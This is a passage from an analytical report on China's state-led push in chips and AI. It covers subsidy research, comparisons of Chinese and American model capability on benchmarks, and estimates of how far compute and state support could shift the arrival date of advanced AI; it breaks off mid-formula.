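3. *Difficult technology delays China but doesn't stop it.* Purified silicon for solar cells is a good example. China made just 2.5% of the world's supply in 2007, partly because the process required very specific know-how and few companies sold the equipment. By 2024 its share was 93.2%. This is real evidence that early weakness in the hardest part of an industry need not last. But silicon makers could still import equipment and hire foreign experts, and the product they were trying to copy hardly changed.

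4. *Export controls help China by giving its toolmakers customers.* This is the most persuasive part of the argument. Chip factories now have to try local machines, much as carmakers had to use Chinese batteries from 2015 to 2019, and Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market has risen quickly. The difference is that Chinese battery makers could still buy the best foreign machines while the government protected them. Chipmakers get the protection and lose the machines.

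5. *The frontier will slow down as transistors approach physical limits.* Transistors are already shrinking more slowly than they used to, and a lasting slowdown would help China a great deal. So far the leaders have made up for it with better chip designs, larger packages and faster connections, and AI chips have kept improving quickly. Some of those methods are open to Huawei too.

China's success in solar, batteries, electric cars and high-speed rail makes it likely that China will eventually have a capable and largely independent chip industry, but it gives much less reason to expect that industry to reach the frontier soon.

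### How long could it take?

The start dates below mark the first serious commercial or state effort. The second column is a judgment about when China's products became comparable to foreign ones. Other reasonable choices would change several entries by a few years.

| Product | Start | Comparable product | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells | 2002 | 2007 | 5 years |
| Flash memory | 2016 | 2022 | 6 years |
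| High-speed trains | 2004 | 2010 to 2017 | 6 to 13 years |
| Car batteries and electric cars | 2009 | About 2019 | About 10 years |
| Airliners | 2008, or 1970 with the Y-10 | Not yet | 18 years or more |
| Fighter engines | 1980s | About 2020, compared with older foreign engines | Over 30 years |
| Advanced processors | 2000, with SMIC | Not yet | 26 years or more |

Older-generation chips resemble the industries where China caught up quickly, and Chinese companies are already competitive in many of these chips. Ordinary memory is close behind. A plausible guess is that China will reach rough parity in HBM in the early 2030s if it keeps access to most of its current tools, and later if it loses that access.

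Leading-edge processors look more like jet engines, although the chip effort has more money and many more customers. The time since 2000 is a poor guide by itself, because China had little need for its own EUV machines until it lost the chance to buy them around 2019. ASML is a better benchmark. It delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with EUV in 2019. The Chinese team finished its prototype in early 2025, so the same 13 years would put volume production in 2038. A follower knows that the method works and can hire people who have done it before, which should save time. But ASML had the world's best mirror and laser companies as suppliers, and China has to replace them.

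Parity in leading-edge processors therefore seems unlikely before the mid-2030s, and 10 to 15 years from now is a reasonable central guess. An unexpected breakthrough in stacking or a change in American policy could shorten that. AI that does much of the engineering could too, since people did nearly all of it in every case in the table. But the leaders would also have such AI. China could still have enough processors to train very capable models long before it reaches parity.

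## Does Chinese industrial policy raise productivity or waste resources?

Solar panels and electric cars show that state support can help build a world-leading industry, but they don't show whether the result was worth the money. Economists who study Chinese subsidies mostly find that the subsidies lower productivity by steering labor and capital to companies that use them poorly. Subsidies that lower productivity could still make a technology arrive sooner. In facial recognition, the closest case to AI models that economists have studied carefully, government contracts helped companies develop more products.

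### Why subsidies are hard to judge

Subsidized companies differ from other companies even before they receive any money. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore overstates the benefit of subsidies if officials favor strong companies and understates it if they rescue weak ones. Researchers can instead compare each company with its own past, but that comparison is also biased if officials chose the company because they could see it was about to grow or fail.

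A subsidized company's gains can also come at its competitors' expense. Suppose a subsidy lets a shipyard win ten orders, seven of which would otherwise have gone to other shipyards. Someone who studied only that shipyard would credit the subsidy with ten ships, although it increased the world total by only three.

Researchers often don't know how large a subsidy was. Publicly traded Chinese companies must disclose cash grants, but their accounts rarely record cheap loans or discounted land as subsidies.

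### The cost to the whole economy

*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff paper, uses listed companies' financial reports and China's land registry to estimate the cost of four kinds of support: cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land. Together these cost about 4% of GDP a year. China's GDP is about 140 trillion yuan, so that is about 5.6 trillion yuan a year, or eight times the announced capital of the Big Fund's three phases combined.

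Garcia-Macia and colleagues then used a model of the economy to estimate the effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy or a company produces from given amounts of labor, capital and other inputs. If a worker adds 100,000 yuan of output at an unsubsidized company and 80,000 at a subsidized one, a subsidy that moves the worker to the subsidized company costs the economy 20,000 yuan. Subsidies tend to make companies produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers tend to make them produce too little. They estimate that such misallocation lowers China's TFP by about 1.2%, which means the economy produces about 1.2% less than it could, not that its growth rate is 1.2 points lower. The estimate leaves out any new technology that the subsidies made possible.

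Some of the waste comes from cities copying other cities' policies. *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary by Stanford's SCCEI of research by Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, reports that companies in cities that do this have lower revenue, profits and productivity. These cities are also less likely to support research or adapt a policy to local conditions.

### What shipbuilding subsidies bought

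China made less than 10% of the world's ships around 2000 and became the largest producer within a few years of naming shipbuilding a strategic industry in 2006. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) models the world industry using data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014 and simulates what would have happened without China's subsidies.

The researchers had to infer the subsidies from how shipyards behaved. When yards expanded far more than ship prices and the yards' earlier costs would justify, they attributed the difference to government support. Anything else that lowered costs at the same time could inflate the subsidy estimate, but the results were similar when they allowed for a time trend or left out the newest yards.

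| Subsidy | Examples | Amount, 2006–2013 | Return if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Cheap land for new shipyards | 431 billion yuan | 32% |
| Production | Cheap steel, loans to ship buyers | 156 billion yuan | 50% |
| Investment | Cheap long-term loans, faster tax write-offs | 37 billion yuan | 74% |
| All three | | 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) | 18% |

An 18% return means that every 100 yuan the government spent on subsidies raised Chinese shipyards' long-run profits by 18 yuan.

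The subsidies raised China's share of the combined shipbuilding market of China, Japan and South Korea by 42%, from roughly 29% to 41%. But 70% of the additional Chinese production replaced ships that the other two countries would have built. Chinese shipyards' gross profits rose by 153 billion yuan between 2006 and 2013, while their Japanese and South Korean competitors' profits fell by 144 billion.

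The return was low mainly because the money attracted inefficient newcomers. During those years 143 shipyards entered the industry, many of which later stood idle. In the simulation without subsidies, 64 entered. The government also spent 90% of the money during the boom of 2006–2008, when existing yards were nearly full and expansion cost the most. Production and investment subsidies would have returned 70% if paid only during the slump that followed, compared with 38% if paid only during the boom.

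Support would also have returned more if the government had chosen better shipyards. From 2013 it favored 56 yards on a "White List", which leaned toward state-owned companies and included only 31 of the 56 most profitable yards. Limiting support to the 56 most profitable would have returned 71%, compared with 37% for supporting all yards.

China may have subsidized shipbuilding for reasons other than profit. Official plans set targets for output, and each yuan of production or investment subsidy raised the industry's revenue by about 1.5 yuan. Barwick and colleagues also calculate that the additional ships cut freight rates by 6% and increased China's trade by $144 billion a year, and they find some evidence that naval shipbuilding benefited.

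Some of these lessons should apply to chips. Memory chips have booms and slumps much like those in shipping, so Hefei's decision to keep funding CXMT through the downturns looks like an efficient subsidy. The national venture fund looks less efficient, because it began investing in AI during a worldwide boom. But shipyards' costs didn't fall with practice, because the technology for bulk carriers and tankers was already mature. Chipmakers' yields do rise with practice, so producing at a loss early on can make them more productive later.

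### Subsidies to listed companies

Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, studied the cash subsidies that companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges disclosed from 2007 to 2018. The total rose from $4 billion to $29 billion a year. They used a language model and human checks to sort the payments by purpose, and estimated each company's productivity from

log(sales) = a + b × log(workers) + c × log(assets) + d × log(materials) + productivity

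Productivity is the part of a company's sales that its industry, workers, assets and materials don't explain. A company that sells more than others in its industry with the same inputs has a higher score.

The subsidies tended to go to larger and more profitable companies, but also to less productive ones. Recipients' productivity then fell slightly further. Even subsidies labeled for research and innovation had no significant effect on productivity and did not raise research spending. Total subsidies were associated with higher employment in the year of payment and a decline the next year, which suggests that some companies hired temporarily to qualify.

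One explanation is that a company can respond to a research grant by cutting its own research budget by the same amount. Consultants and managers also told the researchers that brokers now find suitable programs and handle the applications for a commission, so a company can collect subsidies without changing its plans.

Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive, so it doesn't prove that subsidies made companies less productive. It also covers only cash payments to companies listed on mainland exchanges. That leaves out Alibaba and Tencent, which were listed abroad or in Hong Kong, and most of today's model developers, which didn't exist yet. A company that spends years developing a product before selling much of it would score badly on the study's productivity measure, as CXMT would have for most of its life.

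*Picking 'winners' in China* (Howell, 2017) compared subsidized companies with similar unsubsidized ones and found that subsidies made companies perform worse economically in both low-tech and high-tech industries. In high-tech industries, though, the subsidies also increased innovation. A government that cares more about new technology than about profits could reasonably accept that tradeoff.

### Government contracts and facial recognition

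Facial recognition software needs to learn from enormous numbers of faces, and China's police have the street cameras to supply them. A company that wins a police contract may be able to train its algorithms on that video, then use what it has learned in products for shops or other private customers. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested whether this happens. The same economists wrote the study of government venture funds with another colleague.

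The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and matched them with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with official records of new software. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. They then measured how much each company's software output changed after its first police contract and compared the two groups. Companies in both groups had gained the police as a customer, so the difference between them should mostly reflect access to data.

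Three years after a data-scarce contract, companies had released about 5.8 more commercial products than expected from their earlier output and general trends, compared with about 7.7 more after a data-rich contract. The difference of 1.9 products is a 20% increase over the level before the contract. Companies with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government use, so government work did not crowd out commercial work.

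The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, which makes it more likely that the contracts caused the difference. Police forces with many cameras could still be better customers in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several such explanations, including easier access to capital, a better reputation and political connections, and none accounted for the result.

This is good evidence that the state sped up product development, but not that the policy was efficient, because the comparison leaves out the cost of the contracts and cameras and the effects of surveillance on people. A count of products also doesn't show how advanced they were, although the companies with data-rich contracts also released more of the video software that needs the most data.

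The result may not apply directly to frontier models, which learn mostly from text, code and images that companies can collect without help from the police. Chinese developers are also more constrained by chips than by data. But the government helped by supplying something companies couldn't get elsewhere, which suggests that a domestic supply of advanced chips could speed up Chinese AI much more than another venture fund would.

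### Did Made in China 2025 work?

In a 2025 report for the US Chamber of Commerce, Rhodium Group assessed the plan and found that China had become less dependent on imports, replaced foreign companies in its home market and built internationally competitive industries in electric cars and communications equipment. China still had serious weaknesses in biomedicine, in addition to the gaps in advanced chips and aerospace.

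Academic studies are less favorable, or at least more mixed. In *Does Made in China 2025 Work for China?*, Branstetter and Li compared listed companies that the plan targeted with others, before and after it began. The targeted companies received more innovation subsidies, but there was little statistical evidence that their productivity, research spending, patenting or profits rose as a result. In *When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage*, Hua, Wang and colleagues found that the plan did encourage innovation, but that support works less well for industries far from the local economy's existing strengths.

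These evaluators disagree partly because they measure different things. If a carmaker takes customers from a foreign competitor without becoming more productive, Rhodium Group would count that as a success, but Branstetter and Li would not. China could also have met some targets without the plan, so a list of targets met is weak evidence of what the plan caused. Comparing targeted companies with others addresses that problem, but it will understate the plan's effect if better batteries or machines also help companies outside the plan.

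Judgments of the plan also depend on how much weight each industry gets. An evaluator who weights every industry equally could call the plan a success, while one interested in AI would give advanced chips much more weight. The Chamber of Commerce represents American companies that compete with Chinese ones, so it has a reason to emphasize how well the plan worked.

Even where the plan succeeded, support tends to continue after an industry stops needing it. Rhodium Group notes that the train maker CRRC still receives the seventh-largest direct subsidies of any listed company, although high-speed rail is no longer a central priority. It also finds that in key sectors, profits are declining, private investment is weaker and research spending is growing more slowly.

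### Tighter local budgets

DiPippo and colleagues find that tighter local budgets have left less room for subsidies since about 2021–2022, which helps explain why officials now rely more on mandates and state investment. Beijing plans to keep the government deficit roughly steady as a share of GDP and to sustain industrial policy by cutting wasteful local incentives. It also wants common rules for a single national market so that provinces stop bidding against one another for the same industries.

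Less imitation would make industrial policy more efficient, but central control could also prevent the local experiments that produced some of its best results. Under strict national coordination, Hefei might never have invested in CXMT.

Mandates shift the cost of industrial policy onto companies. If officials require a company to spend 100 million yuan on domestic equipment when foreign equipment costing 60 million would do the same work, the company pays the supplier a 40 million yuan subsidy. DiPippo and colleagues leave open whether the shift to mandates makes policy more efficient or just creates more unfunded obligations. They also warn that the shift rewards companies for political loyalty, sometimes more than for performance.

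Rules that favor Chinese chips help Huawei and can speed up chip development, but they can also slow AI developers that have to switch. DeepSeek, for example, lost time when a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips failed.

### Efficiency and speed are different questions

A policy is efficient if what it produces is worth more than it costs, but an inefficient policy can still make a technology arrive earlier than it otherwise would. Suppose the state spends 100 billion yuan on a memory factory that is worth only 20 billion but starts production three years sooner than a privately funded one would have. The policy has wasted 80 billion yuan, but it has also sped up the technology.

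Governments often want more than efficiency from industrial policy. The IMF's October 2025 *World Economic Outlook* lists technological catch-up, job protection and self-sufficiency among the aims of recent policies. An expensive domestic chip supplier might be unproductive by every measure and still be useful in case the country loses access to foreign chips altogether.

| What economists studied | Efficiency | Speed | Closest part of the AI effort |
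|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | TFP about 1.2% lower | Not measured | Industrial policy as a whole |
| Shipbuilding | 18% return | Much faster growth in output, but no learning from practice | City-backed chip factories |
| Listed companies | Slightly lower productivity after subsidies | No increase in research spending from research subsidies | Established chip and equipment makers |
| Facial recognition | Not measured | 20% more commercial products | Startups with government customers |

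By itself, lower national productivity would barely delay AI. If a 1.2% loss of output reduced China's AI computing by the same percentage, and computing grew by the 40% a year that the government's 2030 target implies, the loss would set China back by about two weeks. Wasting scarce chips or experienced engineers could delay it much longer.

None of these studies examines a field in which a few companies determine the whole country's progress. Most of them estimate average effects, but the date China reaches a given level of AI depends on its best developer and its best chip suppliers. If a policy made 99 companies slightly worse and helped one make a breakthrough, the average could fall even as the frontier advanced. Howell considers this defense of Chinese subsidies, but his results don't support it, although he wrote before the current AI boom.

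## How far behind the frontier are Chinese models, and why?

In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best commercially available American models. In the spring, US government testers had estimated that another Chinese model was eight months behind. Both lags look small given that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

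### Three ways to measure the lag

Epoch AI measures the lag by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, and every frontier model in that period was American. Because this average covers several years, it reacts slowly to recent releases. For open-weight models from any country, the best of which are now Chinese, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

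*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, so for its customers the gap was 52 days.

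By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, announced in July, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If no other Chinese model passed K3, the lag had reached about 200 days just before K3.1 Pro replaced it. Release-day figures therefore make China look closer to the frontier than it usually is.

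Other analysts compare scores on the same date. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3% in October. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model started with 55 points on Artificial Analysis's other measure, the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Three other American flagships had 53. Six weeks later, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American models probably explain much of the change, but Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests between versions, so the two gaps may not be comparable.

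Governments also run their own evaluations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI borrows its method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

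CAISI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and every 200 extra points of ability triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a question that V4 Pro gets right half the time.

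CAISI's latest joint evaluation, conducted in July with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One of the tests requires a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

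### Where the current models stand

| Model | Developer and release | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, October 2026 | Level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index; 93 days behind on 3 December |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba, November 2026 | A rival to the best American models, by Alibaba's own account |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek, April 2026 | Level with GPT-5 in US government tests; about eight months behind at release |

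Qwen4-Max is the hardest to rank. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim, but the company has not released the weights, so Raschka's comparison of open-weight models leaves it out. DeepSeek V4 Pro is now old by the standards of the field. If CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 is right, its abilities were about 16 months behind the frontier by December. DeepSeek has since introduced V4.1 Flash, but V4 Pro's ranking is little guide to the newer model's abilities.

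### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The lag is shorter than it was in 2023 and has shown no clear trend since early 2025. Raschka's release-day figures suggest that it is shrinking, from 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag of open-weight models rose from three months to four in 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

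Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and American action against copying take effect. That is possible, but the main causes he cites were already in effect when K3.1 Pro came out.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. A model four months behind is four points short when the frontier gains one point a month, and eight points short once the frontier speeds up to two points a month.

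### What can bias the estimates?

Estimates of the lag depend most on the choice of benchmarks. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results, found a lag of about eight months.

| Test | Material | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | Public | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | Public | 90% | 96% |
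| SWE-Bench Verified, software | Public | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | Drawn from a public platform | 32% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench, software | Private | 44% | 78% |

A developer can train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, and so raise a model's score without making it more capable. *How far behind are open models?* finds a similar pattern across many models: open ones trail by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. But leaked questions can't be the whole explanation, since V4 Pro also did badly on hacking tasks from a public platform. Easy tests also hide differences, because two models that solve nearly every problem get almost the same score even if one is more capable.

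Whether a Chinese model appears to be behind can also depend on which US model it is compared with. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

Published estimates understate the lag because they leave out unreleased models. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had stronger models than any it sold. According to a Chinese account of the disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Anthropic's public models had gained 9.5 points between June and November, so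 the internal model was more than three months ahead at that pace. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, but there are no comparable figures for them, so the gap between the best private models is unknown.

Some biases make Chinese models look further behind than they are. Comparisons of open-weight models miss any closed Chinese model that is better. Hacking makes up a fifth of CAISI's ability score, although most users never need it, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only part of the test.

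In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The resulting ability is real, but the lag then understates how long the developer would have needed to reach it without the stronger model. Distillation also gives no direct route to the lead, because someone else must build the stronger model first.

### How large a lag should the chip gap cause?

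A rough calculation converts a shortage of computing into time. Call the amount of computing in a training run, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, its effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year for everyone, a developer with one-kth as much is behind by

t = log(k) ÷ log(g) years

If g is 10, a 25-fold shortage, like the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's, would cause a lag of about 17 months. Most current estimates put the lag at only three to eight months, so something else must be helping Chinese developers.

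Foreign chips are a large part of the answer. Chinese companies had about an eighth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, most of it on foreign chips. By the same calculation, having a seventh as much compute as the rest of the world gives a lag of ten months. This may still overstate the disadvantage of the best Chinese developers, because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and one training run uses only a small part of either country's total.

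### Kaplan on training compute

Kaplan's statement suggests that those runs are also smaller than most people assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run.

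An H100 that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a fifth of its peak 8-bit speed, would take 2.9 million days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so about 32,000 H100s could finish the run in 90 days. That many H100s would be slightly more than 1% of the compute Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025, so the largest of these companies could probably manage the run.

Figures for older models support Kaplan's point about algorithms. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, the first stage of training. But o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o only 127, largely because OpenAI gave o1 much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored 137, below o1. A developer that could not afford a bigger pretraining run could still make large gains through reinforcement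 learning.

Anthropic's statement covers only "most" Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest, including Fable, may have used more compute. Anthropic also has a reason to publicize the figures, because it wants regulators to rely less on a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, although doing so gave competitors useful information. Most importantly, the figures reflect Anthropic's own training methods. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains models more efficiently than its peers. A Chinese developer with less efficient methods would need a larger run to get the same result.

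### Finding better methods also takes compute

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because researchers need it to try out ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A developer with as much research labor as its rival but one-seventh of the compute would progress 42% as fast. Working alone, it would fall about seven months further behind each year, or more than a year between January 2025 and December 2026. Chinese developers did not fall behind that fast, which suggests that they gained a lot from work done elsewhere, although the exponents are only one estimate.

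Some methods are also hard to discover on small clusters. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A team with only enough compute for the small run might discard the idea. Once another developer has shown that it works at scale, the team can adopt it without repeating the whole search.

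### How do Chinese developers keep up?

Published methods help companies catch up, especially within China. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe much of their work openly, and the lead among Chinese models passed from Moonshot to DeepSeek and back within a year. Leading American companies publish less, and papers alone can't explain R1. OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning but kept its recipe secret, and DeepSeek still reached a similar level within 130 days. Knowing that a method works can save a capable team much of the search for an approach.

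Efficient design lets Chinese developers get more from scarce chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design makes it cheaper to run. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This is good evidence that Chinese models run efficiently, but weaker evidence that Chinese developers have an advantage in training, since American developers are also making their methods more efficient.

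How much Chinese developers rely on distillation is disputed. American companies and security agencies accuse them of copying on a large scale. DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* recounts that Chinese developers released little of note for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defenses, which critics took as confirmation. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro with a shorter lag than K3. That is evidence against the view that Chinese progress depends entirely on copying, but Moonshot could have got around the defenses or collected answers before Anthropic strengthened them.

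Foreign chips and learning from others therefore seem to explain most of the difference between the chip gap and the model lag. Less dependence on giant training runs makes both more valuable, because a developer with good information needs fewer chips to use it. Chinese developers are still at a disadvantage, however. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, and that closed developers may be able to train on feedback from their users. A company without enough chips to serve many customers has less revenue and less feedback to train on.

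### What did the state contribute?

DeepSeek came within 130 days of the frontier in January 2025 with funding from its founder, so a Chinese company did not need state investment to get that close.

Moonshot's record is harder to interpret. It released K3 and K3.1 Pro after a state-backed funding round around January 2026, which may well have paid for some of the computing. But CAISI had already found its Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, so Moonshot led in China before that round. Alibaba can pay for Qwen from its own business.

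The state's largest contribution was probably the education of these companies' researchers, much of which came before the AI plans.

State-backed chipmaking has so far helped developers run models more than train them. DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train on Huawei's chips failed, but by December 2026 the company was using Huawei's Ascend 950 for a substantial amount of V4.1 Flash's live traffic, according to TechNode. Running models on Huawei's chips can free Nvidia chips for training, but Beijing has also left developers with fewer Nvidia chips by restricting H200 imports.

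Without direct state investment, today's Chinese models would probably be about as capable as they are. The next generation may depend more on state support, for two reasons. State investors put much more into DeepSeek's October funding round than into its first, and the American limits on rented computing give developers a stronger reason to make training work on Huawei's chips.

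## By how much could the mobilization change the arrival date?

State support has so far probably brought China's date for transformative AI forward by months rather than years, and the world's date by less. That could change if transformative AI is more than a decade away, or if American developers decide to slow down.

### Converting compute into time

Extra compute saves ln(k) ÷ ln(g) years, where k is the advantage in compute and g is the yearly growth in effective compute. The last section used the same formula to convert a compute shortage into a lag, with a round value of 10 for g. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms raise efficiency about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the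 two gives a g of 15.

| Compute advantage | Time saved if methods and hardware both improve (g = 15) | Time saved if only hardware improves (g = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2 times | 3 months | 9 months |
| 5 times | 7 months | 21 months |
| 25 times, as between Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 14 months | 3.5 years |

Extra compute saves less time when progress is faster, because a developer without it can make up the difference sooner with better methods and chips.

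The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that growth is steady, that everyone gets new methods at once and that developers spend any extra compute on frontier work. None of these assumptions is quite true. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, so an early advantage can grow. Chip sales are also only a rough guide to the size of training runs, since companies use many chips to serve customers. The results show the likely scale of an effect and are not forecasts.

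China will have perhaps 4.5 million H100e at the end of 2026, about 1.9 million of them from Chinese designers. Without those chips it would have 2.6 million, so k is about 1.75. That brings the arrival date forward by two and a half months, or by seven if only hardware improves. The state is responsible for only part of this gain, because Huawei would have made some AI chips anyway. Beijing has also limited H200 imports. If those limits deprived developers of 800,000 H100e in 2026, they pushed the arrival date back by between three weeks and two months.

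The gain could be larger by 2030. If domestic chips made up four-fifths of China's compute by then, k would be 5 and the gain would be 7 to 21 months. This calculation leaves out the education of a generation of engineers, which may have helped more than the chips, but nobody has a good way to estimate its effect in months.

### A Chinese first arrival

A Chinese developer would have to make up a lag of roughly three to eight months and then pull ahead. Some Chinese companies have the ambition. Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the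 impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

China could close the gap faster by stealing than by doing its own research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if an American company soon trains an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

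Stealing a model would only let China catch up with the company that built it. To reach the next stage first, Chinese developers would have to make faster progress with the model than that company. Automated researchers need chips to run on and to test their ideas, and China had only about an eighth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. China therefore seems unlikely to get there first in the next few years if American developers keep going at full speed.

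### Pressure on American companies and officials

Harjas (2026) notes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that American developers often justify racing ahead by pointing to China. The US government has also avoided limits on AI. Donald Trump resisted curbs when he met Xi Jinping at the White House in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and rejected global regulation again in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

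It is hard to tell how much of this China causes. American companies also compete fiercely with one another for customers and investors, and an administration that dislikes regulation may use China as a convenient argument against it. Even if fear of China led a company to buy 10% more compute, the table suggests that the arrival date would move up by only two to five weeks.

Competitive pressure would have a much larger effect if it led a company to skip a planned pause. A company that would have spent six months on safety work before its next training run, but skips it because a Chinese rival is close, reaches the same point six months earlier. Fear of China can also slow developers down, for example if the government makes them adopt strict security against spies.

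### Published models and methods

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have published the full weights of their leading 2026 models. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese survey of the field, 周力 (2026) puts the price of using them at from a fraction to less than a tenth of the price of comparable American models.

The weights themselves probably do little for the leading American developers, who have better models already. A formal model by Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, helps explain why. Commey studies the misuse of powerful models, but the logic carries over. Publishing a model adds

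q × e^(−λt)

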